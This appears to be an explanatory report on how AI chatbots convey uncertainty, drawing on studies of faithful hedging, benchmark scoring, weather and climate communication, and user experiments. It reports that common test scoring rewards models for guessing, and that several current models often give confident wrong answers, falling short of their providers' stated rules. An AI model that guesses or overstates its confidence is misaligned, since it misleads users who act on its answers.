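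Researchers therefore try to score each claim separately. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) define the confidence in a claim as the share of answers sampled from the model that do not contradict it. If a piece of advice contains 20 claims, checking each against ten sampled answers takes 200 judgements.

This definition also counts a claim as supported when the other samples don't mention it, which is a problem for long answers. If one answer tells the tenant to send her form by registered post and no other sample mentions the post, the claim scores 100% because nothing contradicts it. An invented detail that appears once could therefore score higher than a deadline on which the samples disagree. The problem rarely arises with short answers, and at least 98% of the answers in Eikema and colleagues' training data made a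 single claim.

Scoring whole sentences takes less work than scoring each claim. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) have the model attach a confidence score to each sentence as it writes. But a sentence like "You have 14 days and the form is free" would get one score for two claims.

### The gap between internal confidence and wording

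If a model gives a 14-day deadline in six of ten samples, "You have 14 days" expresses much more confidence than the model's internal confidence warrants. Researchers call the match between expressed and internal confidence faithfulness, which is different from calibration. If the model gives the wrong region's deadline in all ten samples, "You definitely have 14 days" is faithful even though the deadline is wrong.

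Eikema and colleagues score faithfulness by rating how decisive each claim sounds, from 0 to 1, and comparing that with the model's internal confidence. A score of 1 means the wording matches the confidence perfectly, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Three small open models scored 0.52 or 0.53 on PopQA. Instructing them to express uncertainty raised their scores to only 0.55 to 0.59.

The researchers then trained the models to hedge. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions, measured how much each answer agreed with the other nine, and chose a matching hedge from a table based on studies of how people interpret such words. Another model added the hedge to the sentence. In the tenant's example, a "14 days" answer agrees with five of the other nine samples, or 56%, so it becomes "It is likely that you have 14 days."

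After training on these sentences, the models scored between 0.71 and 0.79. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, did nearly as well on two sets of questions it had not trained on, and its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Sampling is needed only once, during training, and the finished model can hedge in a single answer. On a single high-end chip, preparing the data took 15 hours and training one model took about two and a half hours.

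However, the method can produce strange sentences. The lone "28 days" answer matches none of the other nine, so it scores 0%, for which the table's wording is "impossible". "It is impossible that you have 28 days" accurately reflects the samples, but a tenant would read it as a statement about the law.

Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They rewarded the model mainly for giving each sentence a confidence score that matched the agreement among its samples, and also for accuracy and calibration. Then they added "metacognitive feedback". The model predicted what fraction of its confidence scores would turn out to be faithful, and when an answer was more faithful than average, an accurate prediction increased its reward. The multiplier was

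1 + [1 − (predicted − actual)²].

If the model predicts that 80% of its scores are faithful but only 50% actually are, the multiplier is 1.91, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction.

On a revised version of the same faithfulness measure, averaged over ten sets of questions, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3 8B from 0.54 to 0.83. With reinforcement learning but without the extra feedback, Llama reached 0.77 and Qwen 0.51. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to improve their faithfulness. The small models' scores barely changed when another model turned the numbers into hedges.

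These small models are still less accurate, with the trained Llama answering 41% of the questions correctly and Gemini 78%. Llama's internal confidence was also a slightly worse guide to its accuracy after training with the extra feedback than after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its Brier score, a measure of error where lower is better, was 0.26 rather than 0.20. A tenant would probably be better off with the more accurate model, even if it expresses uncertainty imperfectly, unless she can easily check the answers the smaller model marks as uncertain.

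Models may already use hedges consistently, but in their own way. If "perhaps" always meant 80% confidence from one model, its provider could publish a list of what each hedge means. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence over the sentences containing it, then checked how well that average predicted the confidence behind new sentences.

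GPT-5's averages were off by 0.11 within one set of questions and by 0.26 across different sets, so a dictionary made from trivia questions would mislead people asking about housing law. Most models' hedges kept a fairly stable order across sets, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Without unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The choice between "probably" and "possibly" therefore carries much less information than the presence of a hedge.

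Tao and colleagues are more hopeful about simply telling models to hedge. When GPT-5-mini was told to do this, its hedges separated right from wrong answers on SimpleQA as well as its stated confidence scores did, with an AUROC of 0.81 for both. On the other two datasets, the hedges were clearly worse than the scores.

An operator could also rewrite answers after the model produces them. Yeh and colleagues estimate the confidence in an answer, correct that estimate using questions with known answers, look up hedges that convey the corrected figure, and have a model rewrite the answer with those hedges. In tests on five open models, this reduced calibration error by up to 58%. Unlike training for faithfulness alone, this method can correct consistent overconfidence. But the charity would need housing questions with reliable answers, because a correction based on general trivia may not work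 for housing.

### Why training can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, explain hallucination in two steps. The first concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't work these out from other facts, so it has to have seen them often enough. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The same may be true of a local rule about one kind of tenancy. A finished product could avoid such errors by answering from a fixed list and otherwise replying "I don't know".

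The second step explains why models guess instead. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

Abstaining scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score and raises it on average whenever *p*, the chance of being right, is above zero. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40. The model that abstains on those 40 scores 60. The model that guesses scores 70 on average and ranks higher, although it also gives an average of 30 false answers.

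Now let a wrong answer cost *k* points. The expected score for answering becomes

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only when

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

With *k* = 3, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. The guesser's score drops to 70 − 90 = −20, while the honest model still has 60. With *k* = 9, the threshold is 90%. The test would have to deduct 249 points for each wrong answer to match the tenant's 99.6% threshold for acting on the eviction advice without checking it.

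Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other gave partial credit, but under its rules "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. They propose that the main benchmarks state a penalty for wrong answers in their instructions, since a separate hallucination test has little influence when all the others reward guessing.

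The arithmetic is sound, but it proves only that guessing raises scores on these tests. How much this contributes to a given model's overconfidence depends on how its provider trains it and chooses between versions, which the paper does not measure.

Training on human ratings probably also makes models word their answers more confidently. Steyvers and Peters report that people tend to give lower ratings to answers that express doubt, so a model trained on those ratings would learn to leave doubts out, even justified ones. There is less evidence about the size of this effect than about the size of the scoring rule's effect.

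### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures guessing directly. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025). Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that, at the test's launch, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. In October 2026, the firm replaced questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

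The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. It therefore measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of a partial answer or a refusal, on the questions it did not answer correctly. Leading models' rates differ greatly.

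| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The GPT-6.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The figures for Opus and for Carbon at high effort come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

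A rate of 59% means that when the model doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer 59% of the time and declines to answer the rest. Suppose two models know the same amount, and each gets 70 of 100 questions right. The model with a rate of 59% also gives about 18 wrong answers and declines the other 12 questions, so a user would find about one in five of its answers wrong, not 59%. The model with a rate of 4% gives about one wrong answer and declines 29 questions, so fewer than one in fifty of its answers are wrong.

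A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model is accurate, either. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, but a model can achieve that by declining to answer nearly every question. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, but an implied hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is also the highest, at 67. About 12% of its responses were therefore wrong, which is roughly 57% of the 21% that weren't right.

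Providers can change these rates quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut its flagship's rate from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Those figures come from the older questions, so we can't use them to judge whether GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is worse.

Scoring has begun to change as well. Artificial Analysis now gives 5% of its main index to avoiding hallucination and 10% to accuracy on this test. The net score deducts one point for a wrong answer (*k* = 1), so answering raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% sure. That threshold is about right for the tenant's question about recycling day but far too low for the one about her eviction deadline.

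## What have forecasters learned about telling the public they are unsure?

Even if a chatbot could estimate its own accuracy perfectly, its users would still have to understand the estimate and act on it. Weather forecasters have dealt with this problem for decades. American media began reporting the chance of rain in 1965, and climate scientists and statistical agencies have since had to decide whether to express the uncertainty in their findings as percentages, ranges or words. In experiments, lay people usually make better decisions when they are given a probability, and admitting uncertainty reduces their trust only slightly, but people often misread even familiar ways of expressing uncertainty.

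### Misreading rain and hurricanes

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, but the phrase could also mean rain in 30% of the region or for 30% of the time. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' meaning, but only a fifth to a third of people did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, where the most common choice was rain for 30% of the time. Several people thought it meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain.

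Most respondents understood the percentage and could restate it as "3 in 10", but they were unsure of the reference class, which is the set of cases the percentage refers to. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who warned patients of a 30–50% chance of sexual problems from Prozac. He meant that three to five in every ten patients have such problems, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters.

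The survey may exaggerate the confusion. It had no option for people who simply take 30% as the chance of rain, and "30% of the days like tomorrow" is an odd way to describe a single day. In an earlier American study with longer and clearer options, only 3% of students chose the time reading and 3% the area reading. But Begley's *20% Chance of Rain, 100% Chance of Innumeracy* reports that psychologist Susan Joslyn, who tested 450 students, said only about half of people know what the percentage means. The misreadings also had little effect on behaviour. On average, people who chose "days" would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain, compared with 54% for "time" and 51% for "region".

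Viewers misread hurricane maps too. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a "cone of uncertainty", which starts at a storm's current position and widens with each day of the forecast. In *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida* (2007), Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues studied how people read the cone in 2004, when four named storms struck Florida. They drew on newspaper articles, a government survey, 962 public comments and interviews with television meteorologists.

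The cone on hurricane forecast maps covers only the likely path of the storm's centre, and the centre moves outside it about a third of the time. Its width comes from the average error of past forecasts, so every storm in a season gets the same cone, however large or erratic the storm is. Yet some people just outside the cone apparently concluded that they were safe, and many relied too heavily on the thin black line down the middle. Several television stations removed the line, and in 2009 the Hurricane Center made the version without it the default on its website, according to *Cone of Uncertainty*, a review by the US weather agency NOAA.

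Some viewers think the cone on a hurricane forecast map shows the storm growing. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) describes an experiment in which people predicted hurricane damage from different displays. People who saw a cone expected more damage later in the forecast, where the cone is wider, while people who saw a bundle of possible tracks expected less. But people who see separate tracks may give too much weight to a single one when judging the risk to one place.

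In both cases, people turn a probability into a definite forecast of something else. Someone who thinks "30%" means rain for 30% of the day expects rain for certain, and someone who thinks the cone shows the storm's size expects the storm to grow. Psychologists call this deterministic construal. One likely reason is that people want to know when, where and how much it will rain, so they read the number as the answer. Similarly, a tenant who sees "70%" beside "14 days" could think that 70% of tenants get 14 days, and so take the number as a fact about housing law rather than about the chatbot's reliability.

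### Salting the roads

A forecast with no probability can also mislead people. In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), Joslyn says that a forecast high of 53 degrees implies certainty, although the forecasters may expect anything from 49 to 56. Many people already assume that such a forecast could be off, so researchers have tested whether people make better decisions when they are given a probability than when they guess how far off the forecast might be.

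In *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*, Roulston, Bolton and colleagues developed a game in which the player runs a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Each day, the player sees a forecast of the overnight low and decides whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If the roads freeze without salt, the company pays a $6,000 penalty. As with the tenant's phone call, the precaution is worth taking when the chance of trouble exceeds a threshold, which in this game is the cost of the salt divided by the penalty, or about 17%.

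*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) is based on the game, and *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives detailed results. In the first experiment, 284 students played 120 days each and could win a few dollars. All of them saw a forecast temperature. Some also saw a recommendation on whether to salt, and others saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as how many "days like this" out of 100 would have freezing temperatures. The average forecast error was about 3°F on half the days and double that on the other half. These results are for students who had the more accurate forecasts first.

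| Forecast | Daily shortfall, smaller errors | Daily shortfall, larger errors | Average trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| With recommendation | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| With percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| With days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |

The shortfall is how much worse the student's choices were than the best possible ones, using expected costs so that luck doesn't count. Students who saw probabilities made better decisions, and their decisions suffered less when the forecasts got worse. They also trusted the forecasts more. Larger errors reduced trust in every group, with no reliable difference in how far it fell, so the results don't clearly support LeClerc's description of probabilities as insulation against distrust.

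The benefit also depended on which forecasts students received first. Among students who started with the less accurate forecasts, probabilities made no reliable difference to decisions or trust. Starting with those forecasts also lowered their trust in the accurate ones that followed, to 2.4 compared with 2.9 for students who received the accurate ones first.

The recommendation alone did not reliably help, although following it was always the best choice given the odds. Because 17% is a low threshold, the recommendation was usually to salt, and on most of those nights the roads didn't freeze. Students saw these false alarms and often ignored the advice. In a second experiment, explaining the calculation behind the advice did not raise trust either.

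Probabilities made one kind of mistake more common. When the chance of freezing was just above 17%, students given the percentage wrongly left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for students given only a temperature. A 20% chance sounds small to someone who doesn't compare it with the costs. Only two of the 155 students given probabilities described making that comparison, and those who named a cut-off for salting put it at around 30% on average. The tenant could make the same mistake by accepting an answer with 90% confidence. With £5,000 at stake and a £20 phone call available, she should check any answer with confidence below 99.6%.

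One possible remedy is to give both the probability and the recommendation. In a third experiment, students given both did better than students given only a temperature. But no group got the probability alone, so the experiment can't show whether the recommendation added anything.

### "Likely" and "very likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, attaches words such as "likely" to its findings and defines each word as a range of probabilities. These words help its many authors reach agreement, but readers may not know the definitions.

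In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some saw only the probability words, some could also consult the panel's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each probability word.

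| Phrase | Panel's definition | Median reading, no number in the sentence | Median reading, range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers' answers varied widely around the medians, and a quarter of readers put "very likely" below 70%. When the sentences had no numbers, 53% of readers' best estimates fell outside the panel's definitions. Printing the range beside the word reduced this to 41%. The table of definitions helped less, even though readers could open it with one click.

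Surprisingly many people still gave an estimate outside the definition when the range was in front of them. This may be partly because several of the sentences with "unlikely" contained a second negative, such as "unlikely that future tropical cyclones … will not become more intense", and readers lost track of what was unlikely. Some may also have answered with their own view of the climate.

The problem extends beyond Americans. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Most readers took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Adding numbers doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme phrases.

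### What admitting uncertainty costs

Experts often worry that the public will trust them less if they admit doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and others also read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.5 for the figure alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague statement. Across the four experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague statement reduced it by 0.55. Trust in the people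 behind the number barely changed with the range but fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the vague statement.

In the October 2019 field experiment, the BBC's website randomly showed readers one of three versions of a story about a rise in unemployment to 3.9%. One version gave only the figure, another called it "an estimated 3.9%", and the third added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 readers who answered a short survey, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much as other readers did. The word "estimated" had no detectable effect on trust or on how certain the figure seemed. The BBC experiment did not include the vague statement, which had reduced trust the most in online testing.

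*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in a larger study. The researchers told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and adding a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Neither increased trust in the source.

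People often trust chatbots too much, so a small loss of trust may be an improvement, but only if they lose more trust in the less reliable answers. It is discouraging, then, that when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, people's sense of how uncertain it was did not reliably change. Each person saw only one range, though, so they had nothing to compare it with.

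### What carries over to AI advice

Some of these findings suggest how to word a chatbot's answers, and researchers have since tested similar formats in AI answers. If the housing charity's chatbot gives a percentage, it should explain what the percentage refers to, as in "about eight in ten answers with this rating are right". If it uses "probably", it should give the number in the same sentence rather than on a help page. A numerical range is better than a vague "this may be wrong", which reduces trust more and doesn't tell the tenant how much to worry.

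It is harder to make sure that eight in ten of those answers are right. A weather forecaster answers the same question every day and learns the result a day later. If it rains on 60 of the 100 days with a 30% forecast, the forecaster can see that 30% was too low and adjust later forecasts. The chatbot gets a different question each time, and usually nobody records whether its answer was right. The charity could test it on housing questions with known answers, but a model that gets eight in ten of those right may do much worse on eviction deadlines in one region.

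An average accuracy figure is easier to produce, but the tenant can't learn from it whether her question is one of the hard ones. The hurricane cone has the same weakness, because its width is the same for every storm.

Users also lack feedback. LeClerc's students learned the outcome after every decision, and LeClerc had built the game so that the probabilities they saw were accurate. Their results show what people can do with good probabilities and quick feedback, but chatbot users may have neither. Feedback may also explain why probabilities raised trust in the salting game but not in the surveys. The students could see single-figure forecasts miss night after night, while the survey participants never learned whether a number was right. If feedback does explain the difference, a chatbot that admits uncertainty will probably lose a little trust and gain none, at least until users start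 to discover its mistakes.

The chatbot's users have one advantage over people reading a weather forecast, who can only prepare for tomorrow's weather because nobody can look it up. The law already sets the tenant's deadline, and a housing adviser can tell her what it is, so an uncertain answer about the deadline can include the adviser's phone number.

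## What happens when the answer states its own uncertainty?

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to state uncertainty in their answers. In experiments, people agree less often with hedged answers and catch more of the errors. But they also reject some correct answers, and they react to a hedge even when it is unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

### What providers ask of their models

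OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors, along with avoiding mistakes and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves.

The rule about expressing uncertainty ranks fairly low in OpenAI's Model Spec, however. In the first version of the Spec, OpenAI (2024) reserved unbreakable rules for high-stakes cases and set default behaviours for other trade-offs. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, one level below "Do not lie". According to OpenAI, developers and users can override guidelines, so a developer who wants short, firm answers can probably get them.

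Anthropic treats stating uncertainty as part of honesty. In its constitution for Claude, it asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and to avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". This requires faithfulness, meaning that the wording matches the model's internal confidence. In the same passage, Anthropic also asks that the model's uncertainty be based on evidence and sound reasoning, which is closer to calibration.

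The constitution also warns against too much hedging. Anthropic counts deliberately vague answers as dishonest when their purpose is to avoid controversy or placate someone, and does not want "hedge-everything" help. It worries that a model trained to recommend professional help every time, even when this doesn't serve the person, could learn to care more about covering itself than about helping. Operators may tell Claude to decline certain questions, but not to give users false information that could deceive them. The housing charity could therefore stop its chatbot from answering questions about deadlines. It is less clear whether the charity could tell the chatbot to answer them without stating its doubts.

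These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models often fall short. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 often guessed on the AA-Omniscience test.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people can't answer from memory. Everyone could look things up wherever they liked. One group of 114 had no AI. The others saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Four of the eight answers were right.

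One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong.

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
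|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Answered correctly | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Searched the web themselves | 93% | 19% | 27% | 23% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") reliably reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear") had similar effects, but they were too small to rule out chance. Accuracy didn't reliably differ between the two hedged groups, so the experiment doesn't show that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones.

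People without AI did best and were faster, taking 1.6 minutes per question compared with 2.1 for those who saw unhedged answers. The harm is strikingly large, even for an AI that is wrong half the time. Kim and colleagues looked separately at the questions the AI got right and those it got wrong.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
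| AI, in the group without hedges | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answer not hedged | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, answer hedged | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, answer not hedged | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, answer hedged | 83% | 48% |

A wrong answer from the AI halved people's chance of being right, and a hedge undid only part of the damage.

The two kinds of hedge may also work differently. When the AI's answer was wrong, people in the first-person group were correct more often than people who never saw a hedge, even if that answer had no hedge (44% compared with 33%). They were also less willing to use the system again. The first-person hedges seem to have made them warier of the AI as a whole. Impersonal hedges didn't reduce people's willingness to use the system, but they had a larger effect on the hedged answer, cutting agreement from 85% to 71%. If this pattern holds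 up, an impersonal hedge would suit a chatbot that is usually right, because it casts doubt on only one answer. The breakdown by right and wrong answers was exploratory, though, and each figure in it is based on few questions.

Hedges also led to some extra checking. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. However, the groups given AI answers did not differ reliably in how often they used other sources. People also overstated their checking, saying they had relied on the AI's linked sources for about two-thirds of the questions when they had clicked a link on only about a third.

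The hedges were random, so they helped only by making people trust the AI less, which was useful because it was wrong half the time. In the second table, impersonal hedges reduced people's correct answers by about 12 per 100 when the AI was right and increased them by about 15 per 100 when it was wrong. We estimate from these figures that impersonal hedges would reduce correct answers overall if the hedged answers had more than a 57% chance of being right. For first-person hedges, which lost 3 and gained 8, the threshold is about 74%.

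Current models are right far more often than the AI in Kim and colleagues' study, which was right 50% of the time, so adding hedges to their answers at random would probably make users less accurate. Hedging only the doubtful answers could still help, as matching the wording to the model's confidence did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. The break-even figures also treat every mistake as equally bad, which is wrong for something like an eviction deadline.

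### High, medium and low confidence

A system can also show its confidence as a number or label beside the answer. *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 201 people identified plants and animals using a ranked list of suggestions from an older image-recognition model. Those who also saw a probability for each suggestion were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest, and were no more confident. But they would have been right 59% of the time if they had always picked the first suggestion.

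Confidence labels can do harm when they are wrong. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study for the AAAI-26 conference, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People first answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, described as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The advice was right on ten puzzles. The label suited the advice on eight puzzles, with high confidence in right advice or low confidence in wrong advice. It was reversed on seven, and on the other five the AI was moderately confident.

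When the label suited the advice, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw it. When the label was the wrong way round, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The researchers also measured two kinds of mistake: giving up a right answer because of wrong advice (a form of over-reliance) and keeping a wrong answer despite right advice (a form of under-reliance). A score of 1 means people made the mistake as often as they avoided it.

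| Stated confidence | Gave up a right answer | Kept a wrong answer | Usefulness (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 | 2.48 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 | 1.87 |

High confidence made people more likely to accept wrong advice, and low confidence made them more likely to reject correct advice. The second effect was very large, which suggests that people often treat the hedge "slightly confident" as a reason to ignore the advice altogether.

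Fregosi and colleagues varied something closer to discrimination than to calibration, the term they use, because a single answer can't be calibrated. Their 20-point gain is a best case because the label was never misleading in their puzzles, while labels from real models sometimes are. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

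More detail about the uncertainty may help, up to a point. In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making* (Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian, 2025), 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students received diagnostic recommendations from an AI, with either no information about its uncertainty, a moderate amount or a lot. Both amounts improved people's understanding of the system and reduced the mental effort required, and these improvements accounted for better decisions about when to rely on it. The larger amount did not make the system seem more transparent, and the researchers recommend the moderate one. However, the participants could use their medical training to judge a doubtful diagnosis, whereas non-experts may lack the knowledge to judge a doubtful answer, such as the deadline for responding to their first eviction notice.

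### Can users learn to correct a miscalibrated system?

If a chatbot is always overconfident by the same amount, users who know this can correct for its poor calibration. Users of the "Inflated" chatbot from the first section could learn to check its 85% answers and accept the rest, which would halve their total cost to the £1,500 that users of "Sorted" pay. Users can't correct for a lack of discrimination, however. "Flat" gives every answer the same confidence, so they can't use that confidence to decide which answers to check.

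Users need feedback to learn whether a chatbot's stated confidence is accurate, and one person usually doesn't get enough. If a chatbot puts "90%" on answers that are right only 70% of the time, a user who checks ten of them will find three errors on average, instead of the one expected from an accurate label. But she has a 38% chance of finding two or fewer, which would not look suspicious. After 30 checks, she can expect nine errors instead of three, which is usually enough to show that the label is wrong. At £20 a check, that would cost her £600, but the charity can run the checks once for all its users.

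*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and models express doubt, describes research in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while speakers who hedged kept more of their listeners' trust. People can learn this about each other only if they find out about the mistakes, as the students in LeClerc's road-salting game did every day. The participants in Fregosi's study had little chance to learn anything similar, because the labels misled them about as often as they helped.

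Chatbots also change more quickly than people do. For example, OpenAI's flagship model became much less prone to guessing with the release of GPT-6 Astra. A user who had learnt how far to discount the old model's confident answers would have had to relearn this, possibly without knowing that the model had changed.

### "Possible" and "very likely"

Most chatbots express doubt in words, and people disagree about what the words mean. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The interpretation also depends on the subject. People took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. People also hedge to be polite, not only to express doubt. "You might have missed the deadline" could mean the chatbot is unsure,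 or could be a gentle way of telling the tenant she has missed it.

Models use these words differently again. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined earlier studies into a table of the probabilities people assign to 115 such phrases, such as 50% for "toss-up" and 99% for "definite". Each phrase had an average of 336 ratings. The researchers then had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, both now old models, answer questions using these phrases, and used the table to score each answer's confidence.

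How confident an answer sounded by human standards separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where answers that sounded more confident were slightly less likely to be right. Models often use words like "possible" when they are much less uncertain than a person would be, and Duan and colleagues attribute much of the signal's weakness to this mismatch.

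A well-calibrated model can therefore still mislead its users. Suppose the charity's chatbot writes "possibly" on answers it gives 70% confidence and "very likely" on answers it gives 80%, and both figures are exactly right. Checking an answer costs the user £20. She reads "possibly" as 42%, the average for "possible", and "very likely" as 86%, the median reading in the climate-report experiment.

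| | "Possibly" | "Very likely" |
|---|---|---|
| How often the answer is right | 70% | 80% |
| What she takes it to mean | 42% | 86% |
| Cost of a wrong answer | £50 | £120 |
| Loss she expects if she doesn't check | £29 | £16.80 |
| What she does | Checks | Doesn't check |
| Actual expected loss without a check | £15 | £24 |
| What she should do | Not check | Check |

She gets both decisions wrong. She pays £20 to avoid an expected loss of £15, and she accepts an expected loss of £24 to save £20. The model's confidence is already perfectly calibrated, so improving it wouldn't help her. To help, the chatbot would have to choose its words by how readers understand them, or print a number beside them.

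Duan and colleagues' method, VOCAL, learns a numerical value for each phrase a particular model uses to express confidence. It collects the model's answers to questions with known solutions and finds the value for each phrase that best predicts whether the answer was right. For rare phrases it draws on similar ones, so "virtually certain" would get a value close to that of "almost certain". An operator can then estimate the confidence in a single answer without sampling several.

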